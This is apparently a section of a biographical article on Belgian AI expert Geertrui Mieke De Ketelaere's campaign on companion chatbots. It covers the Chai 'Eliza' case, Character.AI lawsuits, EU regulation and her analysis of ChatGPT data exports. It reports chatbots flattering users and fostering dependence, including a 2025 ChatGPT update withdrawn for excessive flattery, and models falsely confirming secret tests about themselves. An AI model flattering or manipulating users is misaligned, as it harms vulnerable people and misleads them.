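In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained that they had chosen Chai over larger rivals because it left some of the safety work to outside developers and rewarded those developers for engagement. He also quoted William Beauchamp, another of Chai's founders, who had admitted on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy. Neither authority appears to have published a decision on the complaints, and no reply from Chai is known.

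### Megan Garcia in Brussels

In early 2025 De Ketelaere invited Megan Garcia to Brussels. Garcia, an American, was suing Character.AI, a much larger platform than Chai. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide in 2024 after a relationship with one of its chatbots. On 24 February the two spoke to Belgian policymakers at BOSA, the federal department that supports the rest of the government. De Ketelaere opened with a talk on the dark side of AI companions, and Garcia then described her lawsuit. The next day Garcia addressed the European Commission.

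De Ketelaere has asked the Commission for stricter rules on chatbots, though she has not called for a ban, and wants companies to be fully open about how their systems work. She has also asked for an official body that affected families can contact. This request comes from her own experience, since Claire's father knew of nobody better to turn to than an expert he had heard on television.

Garcia's lawsuit and others like it had more visible effects than the Belgian complaints. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which TIME called a huge pivot for the company. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death of Garcia's son.

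### EU law and regulators since then

The EU still has no law specifically about companion chatbots, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May for the European Parliament's research service. Several general laws may apply to these chatbots.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave De Ketelaere part of what she had asked for. Its list of high-risk systems does not include companion chatbots as such, but since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, a peer-reviewed article, criticises the law's imprecise definitions and gaps. To apply the ban to a chatbot like Eliza, a regulator would have to show that constant agreement is a manipulative technique and that it impaired the user's judgement. The Act also requires most chatbot providers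 to tell people that they are dealing with AI, a measure the open letter had called insufficient.

The Digital Services Act mainly covers platforms that spread what their users post. In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) found that the act left chatbots in a "grey zone" because they produce their own text. The Commission has used the act against addictive design, reaching a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 over features such as infinite scroll (European Commission, 2026). A month earlier, members of the European Parliament had pressed the Commission to apply existing laws to companion chatbots too, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm*.

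Regulators have taken the most action under the GDPR, the law SAICC cited in its first complaint. The Italian authority blocked the companion app Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. Before the fine, Dewitte had complained that the block changed little, since Replika soon brought back erotic role-play for paying customers.

In 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC and students at Sciences Po in Paris tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) again identifies gaps in EU law, especially in protecting minors and vulnerable people. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* proposes filling them through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is preparing. Companies would owe a duty of care to people who use AI in emotionally sensitive situations,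 and independent testers would rate companion chatbots much as they now rate the safety of new cars. This is close to the testing De Ketelaere called for in 2023, with the advantage that testers could repeat it whenever a company changed its model.

No European regulator is known to have ruled against Chai or Character.AI. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered both companies to explain how they protect children from sexual content and from material that encourages self-harm. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had asked the Belgian authority much the same questions two and a half years earlier.

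## Chatbot data files, The Chatbot Trap and media work, 2024–2026

The public argument about Eliza relied on excerpts from six weeks of conversation. For her next project, De Ketelaere worked with fuller records, using the conversation logs and data files of several people who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots. *De Tijd* reported her findings about ChatGPT on 28 February 2026, and *La Libre* published an interview with her two days later. The project took her beyond apps like Chai to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant but some people use as a friend.

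### Reading a ChatGPT data export

A data export is the file that a chatbot company sends to a user who asks for their data. Notebookcheck explains that ChatGPT users choose "Export data" in the settings and later receive an email with a link to a ZIP file. The file contains their conversations, along with technical records that the app does not normally display, such as which model wrote an answer. In one export, the blog The Local Stack also found voice recordings, requests for AI-made videos and the user's year of birth.

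Such files are useful because researchers seldom see a person's whole history with a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that large collections of real chats offer only snapshots, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. An export can cover years, and its owner usually wrote the messages without expecting a researcher to read them. De Ketelaere could therefore trace how a dependence developed. But she chose these users because something had gone wrong, so their files cannot show how common such problems are.

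OpenAI has better figures on that. In March 2025 it published two studies with the MIT Media Lab. One used automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations and found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. In the other, almost a thousand people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

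In the files, De Ketelaere found that ChatGPT had switched between model versions during a conversation. She also found terms such as "experiment", "test" and "make hidden from user". Other files showed her that OpenAI had classified users' emotions. She concluded that the switches changed the tone of the answers, and that OpenAI was experimenting on its users without their knowledge or consent. *De Tijd* put the claim about experiments in its headline, saying that a single Belgian case had revealed them.

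### Does ChatGPT experiment on its users?

The observation about switching is plausible because OpenAI had announced it, though someone in distress is unlikely to have read about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said a "router" would choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. In September it added that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. After users complained, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

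It is harder to say whether the switches caused the changes in tone. Two models can sound different, but the tone may also shift because OpenAI has updated a model, the app has added stored memories, or the conversation has become very long. Someone could check by removing the technical records, asking several readers to mark where the tone changes, and comparing their marks with the switches.

Some of the switches may have been safeguards. If a user writes something desperate and a more cautious model takes over, the chatbot they are attached to suddenly sounds cold. That can hurt, but it is close to what De Ketelaere asked for after Pierre's death, when she said the chat should have stopped or warned him.

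Her claim about experiments is broadly true, and this was also public before her study. Software companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. OpenAI described one such test in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The users who tried the new version had liked it, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

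Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the flattering version had done well partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back daily. They also found that OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT that year had destabilised some users. Their reporting is much stronger evidence for De Ketelaere's concern than the word "experiment" in a data file, because it shows what the company varied, how it judged the result and what happened afterwards.

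The word alone could refer to a test of the chatbot's personality or of the colour of a button, and "test" is even vaguer. As for "make hidden from user", ChatGPT's exports routinely mark some messages as hidden. These can be instructions to the model or background information that the app adds, and most users would find them tedious to read. But hidden instructions affect the answers, so it is fair to ask what they contain.

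A term's location in the file also matters. OpenAI's software writes the technical records, but the model writes the replies, and models readily produce false claims about themselves. A user who suspects that OpenAI is experimenting on them may well ask ChatGPT, which may falsely confirm a secret test. That reply would then appear in the export beside the genuine records, so an analyst has to distinguish the two.

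The question of consent remains open. Facebook faced the same objection in 2014, when it emerged that the company had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 people to test whether the changes affected their moods. It pointed to its terms of use, but most of those people had no idea they had taken part. De Ketelaere is right that agreeing to a long privacy policy is a poor form of consent to a test that may affect someone's mental health. Testing a button colour doesn't raise the same concern, and a rule requiring separate consent for every test would mostly produce more pop-ups.

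### The emotion labels

OpenAI's research with MIT had already shown that the company could sort conversations by emotional content. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduced a profile in which ChatGPT had summarised a user's technical interests and recorded the user's country, device and average conversation length. An emotion label in an individual's file is more sensitive than either of these, because it links a state of mind to an identifiable person.

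Such labels are useful because a company cannot respond to distress it does not detect, and a search for the word "suicide" misses people who express themselves less directly. So the important questions are how long OpenAI keeps the labels, who sees them and what else it uses them for.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they do not cover labels based on typed messages. The GDPR is stricter because it treats a label that reveals something about a person's mental health as health data, which a company may use only under narrow conditions such as explicit consent.

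The GDPR also offers a way to resolve the argument, because it entitles users to know why a company processes their data. The people whose files De Ketelaere studied could ask OpenAI what each label and experiment was for, and could complain to a data protection authority if it refused to answer. OpenAI is not known to have replied to her specific findings.

She also does not appear to have published the analysis in a form that others can check. Full logs would expose very private conversations, but she could publish the names of the technical fields, the number of files, their dates and a few records with the text removed. The dates alone would help, because a switch in 2024 cannot have come from a router that OpenAI introduced in August 2025. Until she publishes such details, her study is a good reason to question OpenAI but weak evidence of what the company did to any particular user.

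### *The Chatbot Trap*

The book that grew out of this work appeared in March 2026, within weeks of the report in *De Tijd*. Borgerhoff & Lamberigts published it in Dutch as *Loop niet in de val van de chatbot* ("Don't fall into the chatbot's trap"). Naixis later published French and English editions, *Le piège invisible des chatbots* and *The Chatbot Trap*. De Ketelaere uses her research and users' accounts to describe how chatbots keep people attached and what she thinks would limit the harm.

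De Ketelaere also gives a keynote on the subject, which she says on her website draws on two years of research. She describes companions that are always available, agreeable and "impossible to disappoint", that listen without judging, remember what matters to the user and seem to find the right words. The speaker agency nexxworks describes the talk more bluntly, asking what happens if the companion "starts manipulating you".

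Most of these qualities would be welcome in a friend, but their combination, and the way companies produce it, causes problems. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter even if no engineer wants it to. Memory makes replies more personal, but it also makes the chatbot harder to leave, because a new one would have no information about the user. Constant availability isn't harmful in itself, and crisis helplines offer it too, but helpline volunteers try to get callers to other help, while a chatbot can continue the conversation without doing so.

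The title *The Chatbot Trap* suggests that someone set a trap. Van der Goot, a researcher quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *Your best friend ChatGPT* (2025), comes close to saying this, arguing that ChatGPT's warmth is intentional because OpenAI benefits when people use it as much as possible. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent, and it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The commercial incentive is also more complicated, because each message from a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee adds to OpenAI's costs. The company wants that subscriber to renew, which does not necessarily require them to use ChatGPT as much as possible.

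The flattering update of April 2025 suggests that the trap can arise without anyone intending harm. If a company prefers versions that bring people back every day, it will end up with a chatbot that some people cannot stop using. De Ketelaere reached a similar explanation of Chai in 2023, after dropping her theory that someone was toying with Pierre, and it is the most convincing form of her argument.

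In her interview with *La Libre* about who gets the blame, she said that victims are in effect told they misused the chatbot. OpenAI had made that argument in a Californian court in November 2025, when it attributed the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use did forbid some of what he had done, but they are a weak defence if the company can see a user breaking them for months and lets the conversation continue.

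The newspapers covered De Ketelaere's work in a news report, an interview and a profile. This coverage brought her findings to a wide audience, but there is no known independent technical review of the book.

### Transparency and a place to turn to

The profile, by Jorit Verkerk, appeared in the Dutch newspaper *NRC* on 30 March 2026. According to its headline, emails from victims and bereaved relatives "keep coming in". De Ketelaere has thus become an informal contact point for families, and she wants the European Commission to set up an official one.

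The transparency she also wants from companies would not do much by itself for people who are already attached. In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority also called on companion and therapy apps to be open about how they handle sensitive information and to make clear that users are talking to AI (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Pierre already knew that Eliza was a chatbot. De Ketelaere's proposal is more useful because it would also cover experiments and emotion labels. Few users would read the details, but regulators and researchers could.

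The contact point may be the better idea, partly because the evidence can be hard to secure. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, though member states can make their own rules, so bereaved parents may have no clear right to a child's data export. Conversations can also disappear. Notebookcheck describes a professor who lost years of work in ChatGPT with a single click and was told that OpenAI could not restore it. An official body could tell families to save the conversations at once, help them get the export and collect cases in a consistent form, which De Ketelaere cannot do alone from her inbox.

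### Columns, radio and television

De Ketelaere is one of several writers of De Matrix, a column on the technology sector in *De Tijd*. On 23 May 2025 she wrote that advertising in chatbots was unavoidable and that nobody yet had a manual for it.

Her prediction about advertising soon came true. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*. The forecast was not daring, since Microsoft had put advertisements in its chatbot in 2023. Her point about the missing manual is more interesting. Unlike a search engine, which shows advertisements beside a list of links, a chatbot shows them to people who may have spent months telling it about their worries.

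Christakis notes that ChatGPT personalises its advertisements by default and can use past chats to select them if the memory function is on. This is customer intelligence, De Ketelaere's old field at SAS, but with far more intimate data than clicks in a web shop. OpenAI has said it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and does not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Unlike a fixed subscription fee, however, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations.

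French-language media also interview her. In January 2025 *La Libre* asked her about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just alarmed investors. She said China had been smarter in understanding that there are more than fifty ways to develop AI that uses less energy. DeepSeek's engineers deserve that credit, though American limits on chip exports had also left them little choice. In March she discussed ethical AI on *Les Lundis IA*, a programme on an online channel of the broadcaster RTBF.

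On 23 September 2026, De Ketelaere explained how ChatGPT works on VRT's Radio 1, after the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. On 29 September, she discussed chatbots that imitate a dead parent or a former partner on the VRT programme *De wereld van Sofie*, including the techniques these chatbots use to keep people engaged.

A chatbot of this kind needs little more than a language model and either a description of the person or some of their old messages to imitate. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study that suggests emotional fit matters more than correct facts in making the imitation feel real. That emotional fit can comfort mourners, but it may also make it hard for them to stop using the chatbot. A small study cannot show how people grieve over several years.

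People in the Netherlands had similar worries about artificial friends and imitations of the dead. The Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* ("How many pixels is a hug", 2026) describes public dialogues in which many participants feared that AI would promise social contact while eroding it. They also wanted the government to regulate the technology and help citizens deal with it. Imitating a former partner raises a further problem, unrelated to grief, because that person is alive and has probably not agreed to be copied.

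On 10 October 2026, De Ketelaere spoke in the Flemish Parliament about chatbots and personal relationships, at a study day on loneliness and polarisation organised by the politician Peter Van Rompuy.

### A children's book and awards

Before *The Chatbot Trap*, she wrote a children's book with Saskia Martens, *Yoko en de magische ster* ("Yoko and the magic star"), which Pelckmans published in April 2024. It draws on her experience of working in large companies. As an experiment, the two used AI for some of the text and illustrations. They were open about this, as she asks technology companies to be, but many illustrators object to image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission.

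Her awards come mostly from the technology and marketing world:

- **2018:** one of five finalists for ICT Woman of the Year, from the trade magazine *Data News*. Ingrid Gonnissen of the telecoms company Orange won.
- **2020:** a place on the Inspiring Fifty Belgium list.
- **2022 and 2023:** runner-up for IT Person of the Year at the Computable Awards. The educational non-profit Dwengo lists both second places.
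- **2024:** IT Person of the Year at the same awards, the one that De Ketelaere mentions in her own biography.
- **2025:** the Gouden Koffiekopje ("golden coffee cup") of the Dutch marketing magazine *Adformatie*, for a prediction she had made a year earlier about AI's effect on marketing. She was also a finalist in the technology category of *ELLE* Belgium's Women of the Year.
- **2026:** KU Leuven's AIKUL Alumni Award, which the university announced together with the launch of her chatbot book. In October she became one of five nominees in the Legacy category of the AI4Her Awards 2027.
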